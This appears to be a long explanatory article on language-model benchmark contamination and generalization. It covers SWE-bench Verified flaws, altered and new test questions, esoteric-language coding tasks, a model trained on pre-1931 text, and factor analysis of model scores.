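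I would not treat 10 to 11 points as typical of benchmarks in general. The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose elementary exercises are very common, but the experiment applied it to mysteries that had no duplicates in the corpus. One training example in twenty was a murder mystery. On the other hand, the largest developers use much bigger corpora than Olmo 3's, and many now have models rephrase training text at scale, which could create more duplicates. The tested models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody knows whether a larger model would gain more or less. Spiesberger and colleagues say their results show that benchmark gains are confounded but not illusory.

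### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affects the benchmarks that developers use to advertise their best models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the tasks. It became a standard measure of programming ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

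OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests are unfair. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

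The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their original fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers.

These two problems make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the task didn't specify but that a later release of the software had introduced.

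The flawed tasks in the audit amount to about 82 of the 500. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, scored 93.9%. It may have remembered some fixes or used each project's conventions to guess what the tests required.

Anthropic tried to separate these possibilities. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the company's analysis, reports that another Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, discounting similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models no matter how strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious solutions. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it found many of the images in its training data and couldn't construct equally difficult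 replacements.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and memorized fixes are a poor explanation for a rise that large. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are also broken. Some reject good solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

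### How much of a rise could duplicates explain?

Suppose that the score on a hypothetical benchmark rises from 30% for an old model to 90% for a new one, and that duplicates helped only the new model, by as much as they helped the small models on MuSR.

The simplest calculation subtracts 11 points from the new score, which leaves 79%, so duplicates explain 11 points of the 60-point rise, or a little under a fifth. Subtracting the 22 points from the experiment that trained only on duplicates instead would leave 68%, and duplicates would explain 37% of the rise.

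Subtracting points is crude, because a model at 90% has less room to gain than one at 60%. An alternative is to work with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

odds = p / (1 − p)

At the realistic dose, duplicates raised Qwen3's accuracy from 59.0% to 68.9%, so its odds of a correct answer rose from 1.44 to 2.22, a factor of about 1.5. The factors for the other two models were 1.6 and 1.7. A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. Dividing by 1.6 gives odds of 5.6, or a score of about 85%, so duplicates would explain only 5 of the 60 points. Dividing instead by 3.7, the factor for the larger effect, gives a score of about 71%.

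Duplicates would explain less of the rise, and possibly none of it, if the old model had also trained on them. They would explain more if the effects of contamination at several stages of training added up, or if larger models gained more from it. Duplicates would have to multiply the odds by 21 to explain the whole rise.

That is a problem for anyone who attributes such a rise to leaked questions, even reworded ones. It matters less for Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the deflationary argument, which relies on similar questions as well as duplicates. The similar questions remain after the duplicates are removed.

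## Do scores fall when the questions are new or altered?

Researchers can't easily find every reworded test question in a training corpus, but they can ask questions that can't have been in it. Some use questions written after the *training cutoff*, the date when the developer stopped collecting text. Others change the details of a well-known question, such as the names, the numbers or the rules.

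A model can't have memorized the answer to a question written after its training cutoff. It may still have trained on an older problem with the same solution, as the search of Olmo 3's training data showed for most CodeForces problems. Exams also vary in difficulty from year to year, so a lower score on a new exam may only mean the exam was harder.

Altered questions allow a closer comparison than new ones, because the altered version can usually be solved the same way as the original. If a model does worse on the altered versions, either it relied on something specific to the originals or the changes made the questions harder for everyone. Researchers can tell which only by testing people too. If the model does equally well, it can handle questions of that type, but most alterations don't test whether it can handle other types.

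### Exams that models can't have seen

Narayanan and Kapoor report in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that Horace He found GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the ten successes had been spread at random over the twenty problems, the chance of all ten landing on the older problems would have been 1 in 184,756.

Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before September 5 and none from after September 12. Its training data ended that month, and contest problems don't suddenly become harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized solutions. (OpenAI used recent problems for its own Codeforces test, which helps explain the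 very low rating it reported.)

Narayanan and Kapoor infer from OpenAI's acknowledgments that the bar exam was the only one of GPT-4's exams that OpenAI hadn't taken from public sources. GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile on it, so the model apparently passed on new questions in this field despite failing on them in another.

Mathematics olympiads have become the most closely watched exams of this kind. Each contest has new problems, and hundreds of people sit the same paper, so their scores show whether it was unusually easy. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in spring 2025. Such models had already done well on the AIME, where each answer is a single number, but the olympiad asks for full proofs, which human experts graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%.

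*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly held competitions, gives a reason for the difference. When only the final answer counts, a model can sometimes find it by recognizing a pattern or trying many possibilities, without a valid proof. At the time, the olympiad result was good evidence for the deflationary argument, because models that excelled at one form of contest mathematics failed at a less familiar one.

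About four months after that failure, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where about a tenth of the human contestants won gold. Dawn reports that Google's model solved five of the six problems and that the graders found most of its solutions easy to follow.

| Contest | Best results by AI | Grading |
|---|---|---|
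| USA olympiad, spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro about 25%, all others below 5% | Human experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | Google 35 of 42 points, OpenAI also at gold level | The IMO certified Google's result; OpenAI didn't officially enter |
| USA olympiad, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, Claude Opus 4.6 47% | Three language models |
| IMO, July 2026 | Perfect score for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese technology company | The IMO's official process |

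Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports the certification of Google's 2025 result, and Enterprise DNA reports the scores for the 2026 USA olympiad. In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu describes its score as the first perfect one by a language model under official judging. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score.

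Copied solutions can't explain these results, and neither can the amount of olympiad material on the web alone. Every developer had access to that material, yet in March 2026 one leading model scored twice as high as another. Post-training probably explains part of the difference. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that its 2025 model wasn't built for the IMO and worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. But developers don't publish their post-training data, so outsiders can't tell how many proofs these models were trained on.

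### New names and numbers

Most of the research on altered questions starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A student can solve all of them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from AI. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8k on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price per share that makes him $24.

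Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Almost every Phi and Mistral model showed a gap, while the leading models showed little or none. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K, which suggests partial memorization. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

The best models may have shown no gap because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models learned to solve such problems in general. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they think it unlikely that the company filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

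In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made longer versions. In one of the originals, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The longest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18.

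In a third test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the 25 models.

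| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drops on questions with new names and numbers are weak evidence for Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so many of the drops could be chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the effect lost significance under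 every other prompt format they tried. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which by itself could account for the change in four of the eight.

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect, even on the best models of 2024. Some of these questions can be read in more than one way, though. One asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but OpenAI's o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, and a careful person might do the same.

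### Did the drops shrink?

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of changed names and numbers on newer models. GPT-5 lost 1.3 points, o3 lost 2.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9. A model would lose a full point if it failed every new version of just one of the 100 templates. These results are hardly an improvement for the leading models, since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points in 2024 and the large drops were always in smaller models.

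Irrelevant clauses seem to matter less now. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting material to the same 100 problems, and only the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. The stronger models' scores also held up well when the wording or format changed.

Singh and colleagues found larger drops when they rewrote the story and kept the numbers, for example by turning an outbreak of plague into a spreading rumor. GPT-5 lost 7.6 points when they did this to versions of the questions that already had new names and numbers. But their procedure favors hard questions. Three older models tried every rewritten problem first, and the team discarded many of the problems on which all three agreed, because those might be too easy. The largest drop in the paper, an average of about 28%, comes from the setting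 in which the team discarded all such problems, so some of that drop is due to the selection.

### New rules

A model that has learned the general procedure for addition should be able to add in an unusual number system. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on eleven familiar tasks with changed rules, including addition in base 9. In that system, 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy in ordinary base 10 but only 23% in base 9, or 39% when prompted to think step by step.

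When asked for the next number after a given one in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions. As the deflationary argument predicts, it was also better at bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than at bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

Other tasks gave similar results. Python counts list items from zero, and the team invented a version that counts from one. On programs where the difference mattered, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. On logic problems, the rate fell from 99% to 83% when the premises contradicted common sense.

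Still, GPT-4 kept some of its ability in nearly every task, and models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting are matters of degree and can occur together.

More recent evidence of this kind comes mainly from small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used problems whose rules contradicted established facts to test models trained with reinforcement learning. The score of one model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, because the model tended to apply the rule it had already learned. It is unclear how well the leading models of 2026 would do on such tasks, but McCoy and colleagues' tests of o1 suggest that they would lose less than GPT-4 did. In those tests, training in reasoning closed much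 of the gap between common and rare tasks.

### Familiar languages in unfamiliar spelling

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed the spelling of languages in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, many about little-known languages. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in a language with their translations. Contestants work out the grammar from these and use it to translate new ones, so they don't need to know the language in advance.

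A careless respelling could make a puzzle impossible. The Turkish suffix for "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel of the word it attaches to. The vowels fall into four pairs, which a solver has to discover. Experts therefore wrote rules for respelling each puzzle. A new version of the Turkish puzzle can swap one pair of vowels for another but can't split a pair. Two former medallists of the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

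The best score fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled versions. GPT-5 scored the 48%, getting 81% on the easiest level and no more than 31% on the hardest. The largest drops were for widely spoken languages, with average drops across the models of 59 points on a Japanese puzzle and 57 on an Italian one.

The team also tested five puzzles from the 2025 contest before they were published online, and respelling lowered scores by a similar amount, so these drops don't mean that the models had memorized the puzzles. A model that knows Italian can translate the sentences without working out any grammar. Respelling takes this advantage away, as it would from a person who speaks Italian. Scores on the original puzzles therefore overstated how well models could infer the rules of a new language, even when the puzzles hadn't leaked.

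### Would people find the altered questions harder?

Few of these studies tested people, but Zhang and colleagues tested 14 who hadn't written any of the problems. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were no harder. Another group tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones and succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets, so it is reasonable to attribute the gaps in the Phi and Mistral models to their training.

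Mirzadeh and colleagues report no such control. Wu and colleagues don't test one either, but they suggest that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is limited, though not when they have enough time to think and revise. That is plausible for base 9, where many adults would make mistakes on a first attempt because they are so used to adding in base 10. People's scores would probably not fall as far as GPT-4's, which dropped by up to 77 points, but without human results nobody knows how much of that drop people would share. Reviewers checked that Singh and colleagues' problems made sense, but didn't check whether people found them as easy as the originals.

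Khouja and colleagues ran the most careful trial. They randomly gave each of 172 people one of six fairly easy puzzles, either in the original spelling or respelled. People averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions, a drop of 5.7 points. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same six puzzles. The average loss across all models was larger, reported as 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in the appendix.

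The participants can't have relied on knowledge of languages such as Warlpiri or Kabyle. The team suspects that the respelled puzzles looked more intimidating, since people spent less time on them before giving up. If so, some of the models' drop may also be unrelated to what they had read. The estimate is rough, because half the participants did no better than guessing and the standard error is about 3 points. It also comes from obscure languages, so it can't explain the models' drops of nearly 60 points in Japanese and Italian.

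### Why the question type still matters

Memorization of particular questions is no longer a credible explanation of how the leading models pass exams. If models passed only by recalling the questions, their scores would collapse on new ones. GPT-4's score did collapse on new Codeforces problems, and memorization seems to have raised the scores of some small models by a few points. But it can't explain a perfect score at the IMO, or why GPT-5's score falls by only about a point when the names and numbers in the questions are changed.

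The argument that exams are simply in distribution doesn't require models to have seen the exact questions, because the web has plenty of similar ones for every test on which scores held up. GSM1k, like GSM8K, consists of short word problems about money and quantities. Every IMO paper has six problems from the same few branches of mathematics, and solutions to decades of earlier papers are online. Scores fell most when the change made the type of question less familiar, as with proofs in early 2025, addition in base 9, and common languages in invented spelling.

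But knowing the type of question helps much more on some exams than on others. Someone who has practiced on a few hundred grade-school word problems can solve nearly any other. Olympiad organizers try to choose problems that no standard method will solve. Most of the 666 contestants in 2026 had presumably spent years on past papers, yet all but seven contestants lost points. Calling an olympiad problem "the same type" as earlier ones therefore leaves most of its difficulty unexplained. To tell which of the two views is right, researchers need questions with almost no past papers, such as programming tasks in a language that almost nobody uses or problems that nobody has solved.

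## What can models do when the subject is missing from their training text?

A model given an altered exam question can still draw on all the other web text about the subject. In two experiments from 2026, researchers tested models on subjects that were almost or entirely missing from the training text. One team set ordinary programming tasks in languages that hardly anyone uses. Another trained a model only on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers to program.

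### Ordinary tasks in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short programming problems, from echoing a line of text to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Models were asked to solve each problem in five *esoteric* languages, invented as curiosities rather than for practical use. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda has no variables.

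Sharma and Chopra couldn't see what companies train on. They estimated how rare each language is by counting the public GitHub projects tagged with its name. Python had 684,596 projects, Brainfuck had 2,028 and Shakespeare had 11. By this measure, the benchmark's languages are about 340 to 60,000 times rarer than Python. The original version of *EsoLang-Bench* put the difference in training data at 1,000 to 100,000 times. Companies also have little commercial reason to add such languages in post-training.

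Every prompt included documentation for the language, and a program had to pass all six of a problem's tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in any esoteric language, and none solved any outside the easiest 20. The Python results are a better comparison for these scores than the 85–95% that models reach on standard coding benchmarks, which the original version used, because they cover the same problems.

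Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, but worked examples had helped GPT-4 a great deal with addition in base 9. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, 11.2% in Befunge-98, with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code.

Sharma and Chopra write that the worked examples didn't reveal solutions to test problems, but the three they list for Brainfuck (printing "Hello World", echoing a line and adding two integers) are all in the benchmark. A model that copied them would score 3.8%, yet GPT-5.4 scored 2.5%. In Whitespace, copying the listed examples would also have earned 3.8%, and every model scored zero. Either the list is wrong or the models failed to copy a finished program, and that failure would be hard to explain by the language being unfamiliar.

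### Is Brainfuck hard for anyone?

Suppose a program has to read two digits, such as 43, and print their sum, provided that the sum is below ten. In Python, this takes two lines:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

The same task in Brainfuck looks like this:

```
,>++++++[<-------->-],[<+>-]<.
```

Brainfuck works on a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255 and start at zero.

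1. The first comma reads the character "4" into the first cell, where it arrives as its code number, 52.
2. The program moves one cell to the right and counts up to six. The first loop then subtracts eight from the first cell six times, which leaves 4.
3. The second comma reads "3" as 51. The second loop moves this number into the first cell, one unit at a time, for a total of 55.
4. The program moves back to the first cell and prints it. 55 is the code for "7".

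This program has 30 characters. The benchmark tests inputs such as "-50 -25" and "999 1", so the program also has to handle minus signs, longer numbers and carrying. The Python version hardly changes, but a correct Brainfuck solution that Claude Opus 4.6 later produced had 24,500 characters.

The low scores may reflect how hard these languages are for anyone, rather than how rare they are. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero, because models have solved olympiad problems and even some open problems in mathematics. That isn't convincing, because Brainfuck is difficult in a different way. Adding two numbers requires no insight, but in Brainfuck it takes thousands of symbols without a mistake. GPT-5.4's failed Brainfuck programs often ran but gave the wrong output, for example because a position was off by one.

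One of the two researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter. This shows that a person can do the tasks, but Sharma and Chopra tested no one else. They accept that a firm conclusion would require an artificial language, so that researchers could control its difficulty and its presence in the training data.

### Agents that could run code

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to coding agents. An agent is a model that works through software called a *harness*. In this study, the harness let the agents edit files, run programs and keep their work from one problem to the next. They could test their code as often as they liked and had three attempts at each problem. The team left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

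The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The "direct" column gives GPT-5.4's best result with any of the prompting methods in the earlier study.

| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31.3 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 | 6.3 |
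| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 70.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 went from near zero to near perfect with no further training, so its direct scores greatly understated what it could do. The agents also didn't consistently score higher in languages with more public code. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages, but Sonnet 4.6 did worst in it and solved every problem in Whitespace.

The strongest agents wrote very little Brainfuck themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three programs by hand, including a five-character one that echoes a line. Its handwritten program for adding two integers had 1,884 characters and failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, though nothing in its instructions had suggested this. In Python, it could name cells, track the current position and store numbers as separate decimal digits. The generated program passed, and Opus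 reused the generator for later problems.

When the team forbade generators, Opus's Brainfuck score fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. To enforce the rule, the team also took away the agents' command line, which may have hurt them in other ways. Both still solved more than a third of the problems, several times as many as any model had solved directly.

#### A way round the gap?

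One could say the agents avoided the unfamiliar language instead of learning it. They turned a Brainfuck problem into a Python problem, and the web is full of Python. Writing a program that translates one language into another is also a standard exercise for computer science students.

But a competent programmer would also write a generator. Hardly anyone writes long programs directly in the numeric codes a processor runs, and Sharma and colleagues point out that Whitespace programs practically have to come from a generator. The agents also had to work out how Brainfuck behaves, because a generator that gets one command wrong will spoil most of the programs it produces. They applied a general skill to rules they had rarely seen, as the general-competence view predicts.

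A defender of the deflationary argument can still reply that the agents needed both a way to translate the problem into familiar terms and an interpreter that showed them whether each program worked. Programming is a *verifiable task*, meaning that a computer can check the result automatically, but many unfamiliar subjects have no such check.

The weaker agents didn't manage to use the same strategy, and advice alone didn't help them. Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given a written summary of the strategy, but it solved 64 when given a library of working helper code, which was taken mostly from Opus and contained no solutions. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 problems to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

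Most of these differences don't show up on SWE-bench Verified, a familiar benchmark, where the six agents scored between 73% and 80%. Their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11% to almost 100%. Kimi K2.5 was less than three points behind Opus on SWE-bench Verified but 76 points behind in the esoteric languages. For Kimi, success at familiar programming was a very poor guide to success at unfamiliar programming, as the deflationary argument predicts.

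Newer models have almost no room to improve on GPT-5.4's results on these problems. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a new round for November 1, 2026, with at least 40 unpublished problems, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### New languages that aren't built to be hard

A better test of unfamiliarity would use a language that is new to the model but no harder than Python. RosettaBench's *LLM Benchmark 2026* (2026), a personal project, comes close. It replaces Python's vocabulary with invented words, different for each problem, and has models solve programming contest problems in the resulting language. The best of 16 models scored 88%. By the project's measure, only two models lost less than 15% compared with ordinary Python, and the most common failure was slipping back into Python. GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, scored 70% in Python and 0.7% on the core problems in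 the invented languages.

People would make some of these mistakes too, and the project gives no human scores for comparison. But a programmer with a list of the new words would probably not drop from 70% to below 1%. The result suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary is enough to make many models fail, though not the best ones.

Some real languages are nearly as rare, such as FORM, which physicists use for long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that no tested model wrote a valid program on two sets of FORM tasks without documentation. On a third set, GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, completed 46.9%. Those tasks were closer to general symbolic programming, while the others depended on conventions peculiar to FORM. General skill apparently carried over, but it couldn't supply conventions that the model had never seen, and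 human programmers also need a manual to learn those.

The two sides disagree about how much a manual helps. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent learned a new programming language called Cangjie by exploring its documentation and testing its own code. This worked better than finetuning the model or giving it relevant passages from the documentation. But *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found that further pretraining on two recently created languages helped considerably. More text on a subject still helps, though models need less of it when they can experiment.

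### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can only estimate how much Brainfuck a commercial model has read. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) chose the training text themselves. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation.

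To find out whether a model that had never seen a program could learn to write one, the team used the Python exercises in HumanEval. It tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models at several scales. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model got 100 attempts at every problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

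1 − (1 − p)^100

A model that is right only 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of getting credit for the problem.

Even by this generous standard, the models trained on old text did far worse than the web-trained ones. Their scores rose slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

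In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the formula and correctly changed "+ 5" to "- 5". Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, since ciphers are much older than computers and talkie's training text may well have described them. But with 100 attempts, a model that copied the example with occasional random changes might also produce the right answer.

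The large gap between the twins doesn't favor either view, because both predict that a model that has read Python code will write it better than one that hasn't. The general-competence view also predicts that the old-text models will score above zero and improve with scale, and they did. But the solutions are so simple that a defender of the deflationary argument could explain them as light edits of the prompt. It is also unclear whether an educated person from 1930 would do much better with a few unexplained Python functions and no manual.

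#### Language, numbers and knowledge

The team also compared the twins on standard tests of language understanding, numeracy and knowledge, and talkie performed similarly to its twin on the core language and numeracy tasks. So at this scale, a model can learn those abilities without the web's forums, quizzes and leaked benchmarks. But old books contain plenty of prose and arithmetic, so neither subject was missing from talkie's training text.

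On knowledge tests, talkie was clearly behind. Removing questions that were anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest of the gap comes from poorly scanned text and a different mix of subjects. The team also cautions on the project's code page, talkie-lm, that the two training corpora differ in subject matter as well as date.

#### What else could explain the results?

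Some later text got past the team's filters, so talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team's description of such models as "contamination-free by construction" is therefore too strong. Any leaked text about computers would have raised talkie's coding score, but the score is too low for this to have helped much.

Poor scanning, by contrast, made the models learn less from the old text, all of which came from printed pages that scanning software often garbled. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Noisy text may be especially harmful for programming, where a single wrong character can break a program.

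talkie is also small by current standards, and its training text is less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's. The web-trained twin controls for the number of weights and the amount of computation, but a comparison between two weak models can't show what a strong one would do. Even on the past, talkie knows less than the leading modern models. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 94.4 for Kimi K3 and 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. talkie's low scores in programming therefore can't all be due to the missing subject.

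A larger model would help separate these explanations. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, and estimated they could collect enough old text for one at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. Neither seems to have appeared yet. Other people have built models from historical text, such as *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which covers classical Chinese. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model with 340 million weights that cost about $80 to build. As of April, talkie was the largest such model its creators knew of.

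Researchers could also finetune an old-text model on modern tasks and see how quickly it learns them. The model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, lists eight finetuned versions but not what they are for. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found that models with no pretraining can reach surprisingly high scores on hard mathematics and coding benchmarks after finetuning. So if talkie learned to program from modern examples, researchers would have to finetune an untrained model on the same examples to find out how much the old text had contributed.

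## Why do scores on different tests rise together?

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model from scratch to find out what it learns when a subject is left out of its training data, but comparing the scores of existing models is much cheaper. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others too. On the general-competence view, this is simply because the better models have more of some ability that helps with everything. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people for more than a century, and several teams have applied their methods to language models.

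### Correlation and the general factor

This table uses invented scores for five models, which came out a year apart and took the same three tests.

| Model | Year | Law | Chemistry | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| E | 5 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | | 60 | 50 | 30 |

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For law and chemistry, the calculation multiplies each model's distances from the two averages. Model A is 20 points below average in law and 10 below in chemistry, which gives 200. The other four models give 200, 0, 200 and 200, so the total is 800. Perfectly matched scores with the same spread would total 1,000, so the correlation is 800/1,000, or 0.8. It is also 0.8 between law and coding, and 0.7 between chemistry and coding.

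When every pair of tests correlates positively, psychologists speak of a *positive manifold*. Charles Spearman noticed one in people's scores in 1904 and proposed that a single hidden quantity, *g* or general intelligence, produces it. In its simplest form, the model is:

z_j = λ_j g + ε_j

Here z_j is a test-taker's score on test j, rescaled so that all tests have the same average and spread, and g is the test-taker's position on the *general factor*. The loading λ_j measures how strongly test j depends on that factor, and ε_j is everything specific to the test, including luck. A model with several factors has a similar term for each factor.

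If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the example, loadings of 0.96 for law and 0.84 for the other two tests reproduce all three correlations to within rounding. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the differences in scores) that the factor accounts for. Here that share averages a little over three-quarters. With only three tests, a good fit doesn't show that the model is right, because three loadings can usually match three correlations. Twelve tests have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so the model can fail to fit.

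Correlations don't measure how hard the tests are. If every model scored ten points lower in coding, none of the correlations would change. All five models are much worse at coding than at law, yet the correlations are high. So a strong general factor is compatible with Mitchell's observation that models' abilities are more uneven than people's. If every model scores zero on a test, as on the harder problems in *EsoLang-Bench*, its scores can't correlate with scores on any other test.

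### How strong is the factor?

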